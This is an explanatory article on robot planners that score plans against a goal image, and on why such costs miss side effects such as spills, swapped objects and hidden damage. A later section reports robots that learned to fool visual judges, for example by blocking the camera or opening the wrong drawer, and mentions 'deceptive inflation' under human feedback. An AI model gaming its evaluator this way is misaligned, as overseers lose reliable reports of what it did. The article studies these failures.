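# End-state goal images and the side effects of reaching them

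## How a planner uses a goal image

A goal image is a picture of a scene as it should look when a task is done. Someone who wants a robot to move a mug across a table can put the mug in its new place, photograph the table, put the mug back, and give the robot the photograph. The robot's planner, the software that decides how the arm moves, then searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles the photograph. Nobody has to define "moving the mug" or program a score for partial progress, and a new task requires only a new photograph.

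A photograph records a single moment, though, and doesn't show whether the robot broke, spilled or displaced things on the way there. AI safety researchers have studied these unwanted "side effects" since the mid-2010s, mostly with simulated agents in small artificial worlds. Engineers who build goal-image planners have worked mainly on getting the robot to the state in the picture.

### Encoder and world model

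Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel works badly because a passing shadow can change more pixels than a moved mug. Planners therefore use an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into an embedding, which is a vector or a grid of vectors. The encoder is meant to give similar scenes similar embeddings.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 system has an encoder of about a billion parameters, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) trained on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each video and had the network predict the embeddings of the hidden patches from the visible ones. They had it predict embeddings instead of pixels so that it could skip unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. In the robot experiments, the encoder turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or roughly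 360,000 numbers for one view of a table.

The second component is a learned world model, which predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. Assran and colleagues call theirs V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". It has about 300 million parameters and takes the output of the encoder, whose weights they froze. An action here is a list of seven numbers: how far the robot's hand moves in three directions, how it turns about three axes, and how much the gripper opens or closes.

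The second stage used just under 62 hours of training video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The researchers took about 23,000 recordings of both successful and failed attempts and cut them into four-second clips. They used no labels for the task or for whether an attempt succeeded, so the model learned what tends to follow when the arm moves, without any signal for whether the result was good.

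### The cost of a plan

To choose actions, the planner encodes two pictures, the current camera view and the goal image. It then looks for the action sequence that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, $z_k$ is the embedding of the current view, $s_k$ is the current position of the robot's hand and gripper, and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal image. $P$ is the world model, which predicts the embedding after the first action, uses that prediction to predict the embedding after the second, and so on through all $T$ actions. The double bars with the small 1 are the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings.

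The distance between a predicted embedding and the goal image's embedding is called a latent distance. The formula is a terminal cost, meaning that it depends only on the last predicted state of a plan. With a running cost, the planner would instead compute a cost at every step and add them up. The world model still has to compute the intermediate embeddings to reach step $T$, but the terminal cost doesn't use them.

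The latent distance carries information about the right move. For one reaching task, Assran and colleagues computed this distance for a range of possible hand movements. The correct movement was 10 cm in one direction, and the latent distance was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction. That is good enough if the robot can look again and correct itself.

### Searching by the cross-entropy method

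The formula scores a plan and gives no recipe for finding a good one. Most of these planners use the cross-entropy method, which is a disciplined form of trial and error carried out entirely inside the world model:

1. Draw many action sequences at random from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), centred at first on no movement at all.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its terminal cost.
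3. Keep the few sequences with the lowest cost, usually called the elites.
4. Refit the bell curve to the elites, so that its centre is their average and its width is their spread. Go back to step 1.

Suppose the hand has to move 10 cm to the right and the first draw produces movements of −8, −3, 1, 4, 7 and 12 cm. The best two, 7 and 12, average 9.5, so the next round draws candidates from a narrow band around 9.5. After a few rounds the band closes in on 10, and the planner returns the centre of the final band as its plan.

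For each movement of the arm, V-JEPA 2-AC runs 10 rounds, drawing 800 candidates in each and keeping the best 10. The size of each action is capped. The world model makes 8,000 predictions per movement, which takes 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

Averaging the elites in step 4 can produce a bad plan. If half of them pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, their average goes straight through it. A terminal cost reflects the collision only if the collision changes the last predicted embedding.

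The planner runs its search inside a loop called model-predictive control (MPC). It plans a few steps, the robot executes the first, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again from that picture. This limits how much prediction errors accumulate. In most of their experiments, Assran and colleagues set $T$ to 1, so the planner looked only one action ahead. Longer horizons also worked reasonably well but took more time, and the robot could mostly do the tasks by always moving closer to the state shown in the goal image.

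### What the robot achieved, and what counted

The researchers tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour and outputs actions without planning. Octo had also received goal images in training.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
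| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The rates are averages over the two laboratories. In a second comparison, a planner built on Nvidia's video-generating model Cosmos succeeded 80% of the time at reaching and 0% at picking up and placing either object, and it took four minutes to compute each action. Planning in embeddings is therefore feasible on a real arm with objects it has never handled, although attempts to grasp a box still fail three times out of four. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) also gave the pick-and-place figures as its headline result. Those figures depended on extra pictures of intermediate stages.

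For reaching, Assran and colleagues measured the distance between the hand and its target, which ended below 4 cm in all three tests they plotted. For the tasks with objects, they report success rates but no count of what else the arm touched or moved, although they describe some of the scenes as cluttered.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a follow-up by Meta and several universities, scores a trial 1 if the object is in the target position and 0 otherwise. During tests of Octo on opening and closing drawers, the robot broke the drawer so badly that it no longer worked, which is why two other systems have no drawer results, according to an appendix. Octo's own drawer score in the main results is 43%. Octo does no planning, so the broken drawer isn't evidence about goal-image planners in particular. But the researchers scored the planners by the same kind of rule,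 so a planner that put the cup in the target position and broke something else would have received a 1.

Simulated benchmarks work in much the same way. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists the success criteria for five common tasks. In a block-carrying task, the block must be within 4 cm of its goal position. In stacking, the object must be within 4 cm and the hand within 2 cm. All five criteria concern the hand, the arm's joints or the object to be moved. A trial counts as a success if it meets the criterion at any step within the limit, so what the robot does afterwards doesn't affect the result.

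### The same cost in 2026

Planners have continued to use the bare distance to the goal image as a cost since V-JEPA 2 appeared. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how the planner encodes the current and goal images, chooses the actions whose predicted embedding lies closest to the goal's, executes them and replans. They call this a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller, and say it is popular because it needs only a goal image. Their version sums the squared differences, and its cross-entropy search uses 300 candidates, 30 elites and 30 rounds. Hara and Suzuki also use a squared distance, and state that this cost alone determines how candidates are ranked.

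These groups' criticisms of the cost function all concern whether the robot reaches the goal.

Hara and Suzuki found that embeddings can be too coarse. When they estimated the position of the robot's hand from the embedding in the stacking task, the typical error was 3.2 cm, while the criterion allows 2 cm. They added a term to the training of the encoder and world model that makes the embedding hold the hand and object positions more precisely. This raised success on stacking from about 30% to 35%. The cost function used in planning stayed the same.

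Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, object that latent distance need not reflect how many steps remain. They prove that two world models can both predict perfectly and still differ in which of two goals is closer, because stretching the embedding space along any direction does not harm the predictions. In practice, two points on either side of a wall look close together even though the path between them is long. They therefore train a critic, a network that estimates the remaining number of steps, and use it in place of the distance. In a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway, with goals 100 steps away, using the critic raised a cross-entropy planner's success rate from 13.3% to 73.0%. The critic is still a terminal cost, though a better-informed one, because during planning it evaluates only the last predicted embedding.

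Liu and colleagues make a third complaint, that aiming directly at a distant goal can leave a planner stuck even when its predictions are flawless. In their example, a robot must travel along the curve $(s, s^2)$ to the point where $s = 2$. At $s = -1$ the squared distance to the goal is 18. The farthest the planner can get with one block of five actions is $s = -3/8$, where the squared distance is about 20.5. Every permitted movement along the only route makes the score worse, so the best available plan is always to stay put. Their fix is to retrieve a recorded route that resembles the present task and aim at a point a little way along it, still scoring each plan by the distance between its last prediction and the target. On four simulated tasks with goals 100 to 150 actions away, average success rose from 9.2% to 59.8%.

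The same weakness appears on real robot arms. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* gave V-JEPA 2-AC a single goal image for picking up and placing an object, and the model failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. To fetch the object, the robot must first move further from the state in the goal image, which the planning objective penalises. Planning at two levels raised success to 70% for the cup and 60% for the box. A coarse world model plans several seconds ahead and predicts an intermediate embedding, and a fine world model plans the arm movements that lead to it. Each level minimises the L1 distance between the end of its plan and a target.

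A planner that looks only one action ahead has some reason to avoid tipping over a glass, because the predicted picture would include the tipped glass and so be further from the goal image. This protection is accidental and weak. A planner that looks further ahead can accept a worse picture now in exchange for a better one later. It needs this ability to fetch a cup, but the same ability lets it plan to make a mess, tidy up what shows, and finish with the right picture. These experiments did not test this possibility, which is an inference from how these planners score plans. If it is correct, the progress of 2026 makes side effects a more pressing matter for goal-image planners than they were for V-JEPA 2-AC.

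### Side effects and three kinds of change

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced what became the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot gets a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because the straight path is faster. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage many other things in the room, such as the electrical sockets or the walls, and it may not be feasible to think of them all in advance.

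An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should have formalised something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room often reflects what people want and disturbing it will more often make it worse than better. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) took up the example, added scratched furniture and bumped humans to the list of things to avoid, and turned the problem into a small computer game in which the agent pushes a box.

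*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the agent's intended ones. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The authors stress that such effects can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the system's knowledge of its surroundings is incomplete. A better photograph of the goal therefore won't be enough to prevent them.

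A side effect is a change made in pursuit of a goal but unwanted by the person who set that goal. Sorting changes by their relation to the task helps identify side effects. Intended changes are those specified by the goal, such as the box standing on the other side of the room. Instrumental changes are those needed to reach the goal, such as the robot crossing the floor and perhaps opening a door. Collateral changes, such as the broken vase, are neither intended nor instrumental.

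Classifying a change as instrumental or collateral doesn't settle whether it is unwanted. The robot's motors warm the air a little, a collateral change that nobody minds. If the robot saws through a locked door to get the box out, the damage is instrumental to its plan, but the owner will be angry. Most side effects are collateral changes, but an instrumental change can also be a side effect, especially if the robot had a less damaging way to reach the goal.

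In the vase story, the reward for moving the box leaves out the vase, but a goal image of the finished room includes it, whole and in its usual place, even if the photographer never thought about it. Shards in the last frame would increase the distance to the goal image, provided the encoder detects them, so the planner has some reason to leave the scene looking right at the end. The remaining problem is the many side effects that don't show at the end.

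### A mug, a glass and three plans

Suppose a planner must move a mug from one end of a table to the other, and a glass of clear water stands between the two places. The goal image shows the mug in its new position and the glass where it was. The planner can look ahead to the end of the job, and its search has found three plans worth comparing. The numbers are invented and their scale is arbitrary. A lower number means a closer match to the goal image.

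| Plan | What happens | Terminal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The mug stays at the wrong end of the table | 0.047 |
| A | The arm carries the mug round the glass | 0.010 |
| B | The arm pushes the glass aside, moves the mug, and puts the glass back | 0.010 |
| C | The arm tips the glass, the water runs off the table out of view, and the arm moves the mug and sets the glass upright | 0.008 |

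Doing nothing has a high cost because the mug is plainly in the wrong place. No plan has zero cost, since the world model's predictions are imperfect and the mug never lands exactly where it stood in the photograph. Plans A and B have the same cost because they end with the same scene, a full glass in its old position.

Plan C ends with an empty glass and water on the floor. But clear water in a glass is hard to see, and the camera doesn't cover the floor. The plan's small lead over A and B could come from something as trivial as the mug ending up a few millimetres closer to its position in the photograph.

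The mug's new position is an intended change, the arm's movements are instrumental, and the spilled water is collateral, clearly a side effect. Pushing the glass aside in plan B is harder to classify. It is instrumental to that plan because it clears the way, but plan A doesn't need it.

The planner chooses plan C because it has the lowest cost. Moving the mug by plan A already lowers the cost by 0.037, and the spill in plan C lowers it by another 0.002. A person would never accept a spill for so small a gain, but a planner that minimises terminal cost favours any reduction, however small. If plan C's cost had been 0.011 instead, A and B would have tied for first place, and nothing in the cost would have favoured leaving a full glass of water alone.

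## Damage that the final image cannot show

Plan C leaves an empty glass and a puddle on the floor. A better encoder might detect the missing water in the last frame, but no encoder could detect the puddle there because it is outside the picture.

Anyone about to give a robot a goal image can check for both problems in advance:

1. Look at the photograph at the size the planner uses. A chip in the rim of a glass may vanish at that size.
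2. List everything the arm could touch, knock or drip on, including things outside the frame.
3. For each item, ask what could happen to it that would leave this photograph unchanged.
4. For each answer, name a sensor or a moment that would reveal the damage. If there isn't one, take the item away before the robot starts, or don't rely on the picture to protect it.

Step 3 is the hard one, because people naturally check a photograph for what it shows.

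### Why a better encoder may not help

Let the final observation be everything the planner's sensors record at the end of a plan. Write $o(a)$ for the final observation after action sequence $a$, $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the goal image and $D$ for any measure of distance between embeddings. The terminal cost is

$$C(a) = D\big(f(o(a)),\, f(g)\big)$$

Suppose two action sequences end in the same observation, so $o(a) = o(b)$. The encoder then gives both observations the same embedding, $f(o(a)) = f(o(b))$. Both embeddings are equally far from $f(g)$, so $C(a) = C(b)$.

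The proof assumes nothing about $f$ and $D$ except that equal inputs give equal outputs. It therefore also covers a trained critic used in place of the distance, and any other score computed from the final image alone. If chance affects the outcome, two plans that produce each final image with the same probability have the same average cost.

Real planners score predicted embeddings, so errors in the world model could give different scores to two plans that would end in the same scene. Those errors could favour the destructive plan as easily as the careful one. Even with equal scores, the two plans wouldn't necessarily be equally likely, because the cross-entropy method starts from random movements, which probably produce a shove more often than a careful detour.

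A similar rule applies to damage that shows in the picture but barely changes the embedding. For the L1 distance, the triangle inequality gives

$$|C(a) - C(b)| \le \lVert f(o(a)) - f(o(b)) \rVert_1$$

The planner's scores for two plans can't differ by more than the distance between their final embeddings. If a chipped rim shifts the embedding by 0.001, avoiding the chip improves a plan's score by at most 0.001, and the planner will choose a plan that chips the rim if it gains more than that elsewhere.

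Comparing photographs of the end states that a careful plan and a damaging plan would produce shows which limit applies. If the photographs are the same, the planner needs more observations, taken from another place, at another time or with another kind of sensor. If the photographs differ but their embeddings are nearly the same, a better encoder can help.

Adding sensors reduces the number of plans that look alike, but it doesn't remove the limit. Even if a whole video replaces $o(a)$, the same proof shows that two plans with identical videos get identical scores.

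A related problem occurs in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns what people want from their judgements of its behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses what happens when the judges see only part of the situation. If the system assumes that they saw everything, it can learn behaviour that looks better to them than it is, which the paper calls "deceptive inflation". Even a system that knows what the judges could see may be unable to work out what they want, because their feedback can fit several different sets of preferences. The analysis assumes an idealised human judge, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic.

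### Objects put back and objects exchanged

If a planner pushes a glass aside and later puts it back, the final image doesn't show that the glass moved. Such a move is often harmless. But a surveyor's level that somebody spent an hour adjusting may need adjusting again, even if it is returned to exactly the same place. A final image from a second camera would also miss the move, while frames taken partway through the job would show it, even from the original camera.

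Substitution means replacing a damaged or moved object with one that looks the same in the final image. A robot might drop a plate, sweep the pieces off the table and take an identical plate from the stack. The owner may not care if the plate was cheap, but will care very much if the robot swaps two unlabelled pill bottles. A photograph can't reveal either substitution because it records what an object looks like and doesn't establish which object it is. A continuous video would reveal the exchange if both objects stay in view. Otherwise, detecting it requires an identifying tag or, for the plate, a count of those left in the cupboard. An impact penalty can also miss a substitution, depending on how the state used for comparison is represented.

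Some visual checks accept substitutes by design. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) had the language model GPT-4o judge from videos whether robots had completed their tasks. The frames were small and blurry, so the prompt told the model to ignore the identity of specific objects when necessary. If the task was to put a certain item in a basket, putting any item in the basket would count.

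### Damage out of sight

A camera aimed at a table misses the floor, the far side of every object and whatever lies under the objects. A second camera aimed at the back of a vase can show a crack there, but a scratch under a mug stays hidden until somebody lifts the mug.

Closed packaging hides damage to its contents from every camera angle. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a robot picking up a bag of chips. The user wants the robot to hold the bag by its edges so the chips stay intact, but the gripper often squeezes the middle. The bag may look the same afterwards even if the chips are broken. A force sensor in the gripper would measure how hard it squeezed, and a video would at least show where it held the bag.

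Other properties don't appear in an ordinary photograph. A gripper that has handled raw chicken can contaminate a salad bowl without changing its appearance. A video would show the gripper touching both, but whoever checks it has to know why that matters. A hot pan can look like a cold one, though a thermal camera would show the difference. A robot that grips a jar too firmly may turn the lid far enough to break the seal. The turning force would reveal this if the robot measured it and the cost function used the measurement.

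### Small changes and late ones

V-JEPA 2's encoder divides a picture into 256 cells. Suppose that a cracked saucer changes only one cell, by 0.5, and that the planner scores each plan by averaging the differences over all cells. The crack then adds at most 0.5/256, or about 0.002, to the average, which is no more than plan C's lead over plan A. These numbers are invented, and real encoders mix information between cells, so a real crack would affect more than one. But a slight change in daylight affects many cells and can easily outweigh the crack.

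Compressing the image further loses more detail. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2025) compared planners that keep a grid of embeddings for each image with planners that use a single vector. In a simulated task with loose granular material, the grid planner succeeded in 75% of trials and the single-vector planner in 20%. With a rope, the figures were 63% and 37%. The researchers attributed the gap to lost spatial information. They measured only whether the planner reached its goal, not damage, but an embedding too coarse to locate a rope is unlikely to capture a hairline crack.

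Some damage appears only after the final image is taken. A bottle with a loosened cap may look fine when the robot finishes, then leak for an hour. A fridge door left a few millimetres open looks closed in the photograph, and the food spoils overnight. A camera that keeps recording will eventually show the leak, but too late for the planner to choose differently. To avoid such harm, the planner needs to predict what will happen after its own actions end.

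| Damage | What limits detection | Final picture from a second camera | Video of the whole job | Force sensor in the gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved and put back | Observation | No | Yes | Often, from the contact |
| Object exchanged for a lookalike | Observation | Rarely | Yes, if the exchange is in view | Only if the weights differ |
| Damage behind something or out of frame | Observation | Yes, if it covers the spot | Only if the accident is in view | May register a knock |
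| Crushed contents or broken seal | Observation | No | Shows the grip, not the damage | Often, from the force of the grip |
| Contamination | Observation | No | Shows the contact | No |
| Heat | Observation | Only a thermal camera | May show the cause | No |
| Slight visible change | Encoder | Yes, if it is closer | Little help | Sometimes |
| Harm after the last frame | Observation | Rarely | Yes, if recording continues | Rarely |

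A video would help in more of these cases than any other single addition, but only if the planner uses it. If the cost function evaluates only the last frame, recording a spill makes no difference to the plan.

### Visual checks that robots have satisfied without doing the task

In the best-known case, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that shows people pairs of short video clips, asks which comes closer to the goal, and trains the robot on a reward function that fits their answers. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The fault lay mainly in the observation, since people judged the clips but could not tell from a single viewpoint how far away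 the hand was.

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, now do much of this judging, and robots have learned to get high scores from them in much the same way. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random movements, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. When GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models supplied the estimates, many of the robots scored high on estimated progress but almost never succeeded. The models mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a hand near an object for a grasp. Robots learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the models confidently reported success.

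The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. A false judgment of success was the main cause of 42% of failures with GPT-5 as the judge, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event or couldn't identify an object's state, and it usually gave uncertain cases a low score. The comparison comes from SOLE-R1's own developers and uses rival models from 2025. The developers also say that SOLE-R1 can't replace safety mechanisms on a physical robot.

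A robot can also earn a high score for a failure that is visible in the images. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates a robot's attempts from eight video frames and a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

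They also counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, whether or not the middle one opened too. With Robometer, this count rose by 15.7 points. So about 5 points of the increase came from attempts that completed the task but also opened the upper drawer, which nobody had asked for. These attempts still count as ordinary successes in a success rate. On a real arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened only the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% before training.

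The frames show which drawer is open, so the error comes from the judge, Robometer. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Training makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the attempts it can replace, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both spread, replacing attempts that did little.

Luo and colleagues largely removed the effect by editing the frames before Robometer scored them. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position in the simulator and rendered the frames again. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell to 0.19, and training no longer made this failure much more common. This repair stops rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object, but it can't penalize the disturbance because the new frames don't show it.

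These systems learn from written instructions, whereas a goal image would at least show which drawer should be open. But a planner that uses a goal image still depends on its encoder to distinguish the two drawers, and on its world model to predict what will happen. Quevedo and colleagues found that a video world model could make an orange disappear or turn one object into another. When they added a little random noise to a robot's actions, its success rate was 9% in the original simulator but 50% in the world model, as judged by GPT-4o. A predicted image can therefore show no damage when the real one would.

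In an earlier version of their system, Quevedo and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the first and last frames of each video. It judged success correctly in 59% to 83% of cases, depending on the group of simulated tasks, and they report that giving it the whole video raised accuracy significantly. The last frame ought to show whether a robot has done its task. If two frames are often too few to judge that, they are a poor basis for judging what happened in between.

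### Blind spots from dropped patches

Some planners discard part of the image to save time. Much of the computation needed for prediction grows with the square of the number of patches in the encoder's grid, so Chun and colleagues had their planner drop a new random set of patches each time it replanned. In PushT, a simulated pushing task, dropping half the patches cut planning time per iteration from 173 to 82 seconds. Across six simulated tasks, the average success rate was 69.7%, compared with 69.8% using all the patches.

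One more selective method kept the patches that the encoder drew on most, as measured by attention. It often did worse, though the researchers had expected it to do better, because it picks its patches from still pictures and the scene then moves. Once an object enters a region of dropped patches, every candidate action leads to the same prediction in the remaining patches, so the planner can't rank them. The researchers call this a "blind spot".

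The clearest result comes from a navigation task called Wall, with half the patches dropped and no position readings in the planner's cost function. The planner succeeded in 21.7% of trials with attention-based selection and in 58.3% with random selection. With position readings and no vision, it succeeded in 16.7%. In PushT, dropping half the patches completely hid the moving agent in 3.1% of states with random selection and in 18% to 27% with the four selective methods tested.

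The proof about identical observations applies here on a small scale, because a cost function computed from the remaining patches can't distinguish plans that differ only in the dropped ones. The experiments measured whether the agent got lost and whether it failed its task, but not side effects, so they don't show that dropping patches causes damage.

Even so, they suggest where a planner might fail to penalize damage. A method that keeps only the patches most relevant to a task would tend to discard those showing other objects, such as the glass of water, and the planner could then tip the glass without penalty. With random dropping, the glass has a new chance of being visible each time the planner replans, but if its patches are dropped at the wrong moment, it may already be on its side in the next image. Using all the patches removes this blind spot, but not those caused by the camera.

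### Does damage usually leave a trace?

Somebody might object that these cases are contrived because accidents usually leave visible traces. Broken glass scatters, spilled wine leaves a stain, and toppled objects lie where they fell. A cost function that compares the whole scene with the goal image would therefore detect most accidents.

This is a good reply if the camera covers the place where the debris ends up and the damage changes the embedding by more than the plan gains elsewhere. The robot must also lack the time or means to tidy up, and the search must include a cleaner way to do the task. Red wine spilled on a white tablecloth comes close to meeting all of these conditions if the robot has no spare tablecloth, but water spilled on a bare table does not.

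A planner selects among its plans by how their endings look, so experience of ordinary accidents may be a poor guide to whether its damage will be visible. Suppose that 95 of every 100 damaging plans leave a visible mess. The planner rejects those 95 because their predicted images are far from the goal image, so any damaging plan it chooses probably comes from the other five. The damage in chosen plans may therefore usually leave no visible trace, even if most damage does.

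Luo and colleagues' results show this kind of selection. Most of the robot's failures looked like failures and scored low, so Robometer was good at telling successes from failures overall. Training then made the one kind of failure that looked like success more common.

Visible traces offer even less protection when the planner looks far enough ahead to tidy up.

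## Separating wanted changes from unwanted ones in a picture of the whole scene

Even when damage is visible in the last frame, other differences can outweigh it, because a planner that compares whole images adds up every difference from the goal image, including those that nobody cares about.

The picture therefore specifies too much. If the robot's arm was on the left when somebody took the photograph, finishing with the arm on the left would improve the match. If a fruit bowl has moved since then, moving it back would also improve the match, as would pushing a phone off the table if somebody has put one there.

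The picture also specifies too little. It shows the glass upright and in its place, but it shows the folds in the tablecloth in the same detail, and nothing in it marks the glass as the thing to leave alone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) connects such gaps with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. Whoever describes a task has to state what stays the same as well as what changes.

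### Visible area sets the price

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, start from a typical whole-image cost. Their encoder divides an image into 256 patches, and the cost is the mean squared error between the predicted patch embeddings and those of the goal image:

$$C(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256} d_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(z_{ij} - z_{g,ij}\right)^2$$

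Here $z_{ij}$ is the $j$-th value in the predicted embedding of patch $i$, $z_{g,ij}$ is the corresponding value for the goal image, and $D$ is the number of values per patch (1,280 in their system). Every patch has the same weight.

On the invented tabletop, suppose that the mug covers 6 patches and the glass 2, and that $d_i$ is 1 for a wrong patch and 0 for a right one. If the mug stays at the wrong end of the table, 12 patches are wrong. Six show a mug where the goal image shows bare table, and six show bare table where the goal image shows a mug. The cost is 12/256, or 0.047, which is the cost of doing nothing in the earlier comparison of plans. A misplaced glass makes 4 patches wrong, so its cost is 4/256, or 0.016.

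With these penalties, a planner would misplace two such glasses if that were the only way to get the mug right. Misplacing a newspaper that covers 40 patches would add a penalty of 0.31, twenty times that for the glass, though nobody minds where a newspaper lies. Knocking the glass off the table and out of view adds only 0.008, half the penalty for sliding it to one side, because the only wrong patches are the two where it used to stand.

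By the same arithmetic, the cost can be a poor guide even for the mug. Once the mug no longer overlaps its target, 12 patches are wrong whether it is 10 cm or 60 cm away.

### How real encoders weigh a scene

Real patches can be partly right, but experiments have found a similar imbalance, caused mainly by the robot's own arm. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) positioned a simulated arm and an object independently to compare two errors: a hand 5 cm from its position in the goal image, and an object just far enough from its target to fail the task. In all nine object tasks, the misplaced hand raised the planner's cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as the misplaced object did.

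The arm filled about half of each image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance between the start and goal embeddings. The planner failed all 72 attempts at tasks with objects, even with a perfect simulator in place of a world model. A simple linear readout could still locate the object from the same embeddings, so the encoder had captured its position, but the arm contributed far more to the distance than the object did.

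In simulated kitchens, *DOCK* (Liu and Ding, 2026) split the cost by what each patch showed. The background accounted for 64.1% of it, the robot for 33.1% and the object for 2.8%. Because a planner only compares candidates, each region's contribution to the differences between their scores matters more. The object contributed 0.31% of that variation. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, the cost favoured the successful one 51.4% of the time, barely above chance. A nearby glass would count as background in this split, along with the walls and the worktop.

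Some benchmarks make the robot's pose part of the task. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) used PushT, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A run succeeds only if the combined position error of block and pusher is below 20 units and the block's angle is within 20 degrees. In one scene, two runs left the block in similar poses with acceptable angles, but one failed on the combined position error. The pusher's final position doesn't matter to someone who wants the block moved.

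Matching the arm's pose does less harm when the target is close. Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode, and the planner then solved 65 of the 72 object attempts with the same cost function. Copying the arm's recorded movements moved the object as in the recording, and would presumably also knock anything else the arm had knocked there.

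### Comparing the pictures before and after

A person who sees a table before and after a job can usually guess what the job was, because most of the scene is the same. A planner has both pictures too, and could use them like this:

1. Encode the starting image and the goal image, and compute the difference for each patch.
2. Mark patches with a large difference as changed and those with a small difference as unchanged.
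3. Mark a patch as unknown if the arm covers it or if the difference is borderline.
4. Give the changed patches their normal weight, raise the weight of the unchanged ones, and leave the unknown ones out.

With the unchanged patches at five times their normal weight, the penalty for sliding the glass to a new place is 20/256, or 0.078. That is more than the penalty for leaving the mug at the wrong end of the table, so the planner would no longer slide the glass aside to get the mug into place. The penalty for knocking the glass out of view is still only 0.039, so the planner would still do that to place the mug unless the weight exceeded six.

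The planners described so far don't weight patches this way. *Cleanly-DINO* (2026) comes closer. It measures how far each patch has progressed from its initial to its final appearance, and its overall score is the minimum over the patches, whereas the usual cost is the mean. One unfinished patch therefore keeps the score low even if all the others are finished, so a small object can matter as much as a large one. But the method measures progress on a task, and only in the parts of the image selected by a mask, so it doesn't guard against other changes to the scene.

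The comparison identifies differences between the two photographs, some of which may be accidental. If the fruit bowl moved between photographs, its patches count as changed, and the planner will try to move it back. Taking the photographs within a minute of each other makes such accidents less likely.

A plan that finishes with the arm above a spill gets no penalty for the patches the arm covers, because they count as unknown. The designer can require the robot to park its arm out of view before the last frame, which also makes the arm's pose in the photograph irrelevant.

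Raising the weights also makes the planner more sensitive to its own prediction errors. If the predictions for two equally careful plans differ by 0.01 in each of 240 unchanged patches, then at five times the normal weight the difference adds 12/256 to one plan's cost, as much as a misplaced mug would.

### Masking everything except the target

A more common remedy is to hide everything except the object the robot should move. This requires a way to find that object in the goal image and in each predicted image.

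In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) did this with a real robot arm, using a world model that predicts images. They selected the target with a segmentation model, which outlines objects in a picture. They then blanked out the rest of the predicted and goal images, encoded what remained, and measured the distance between the two embeddings. By changing the mask, they could make the planner move three cubes to their target positions or only one.

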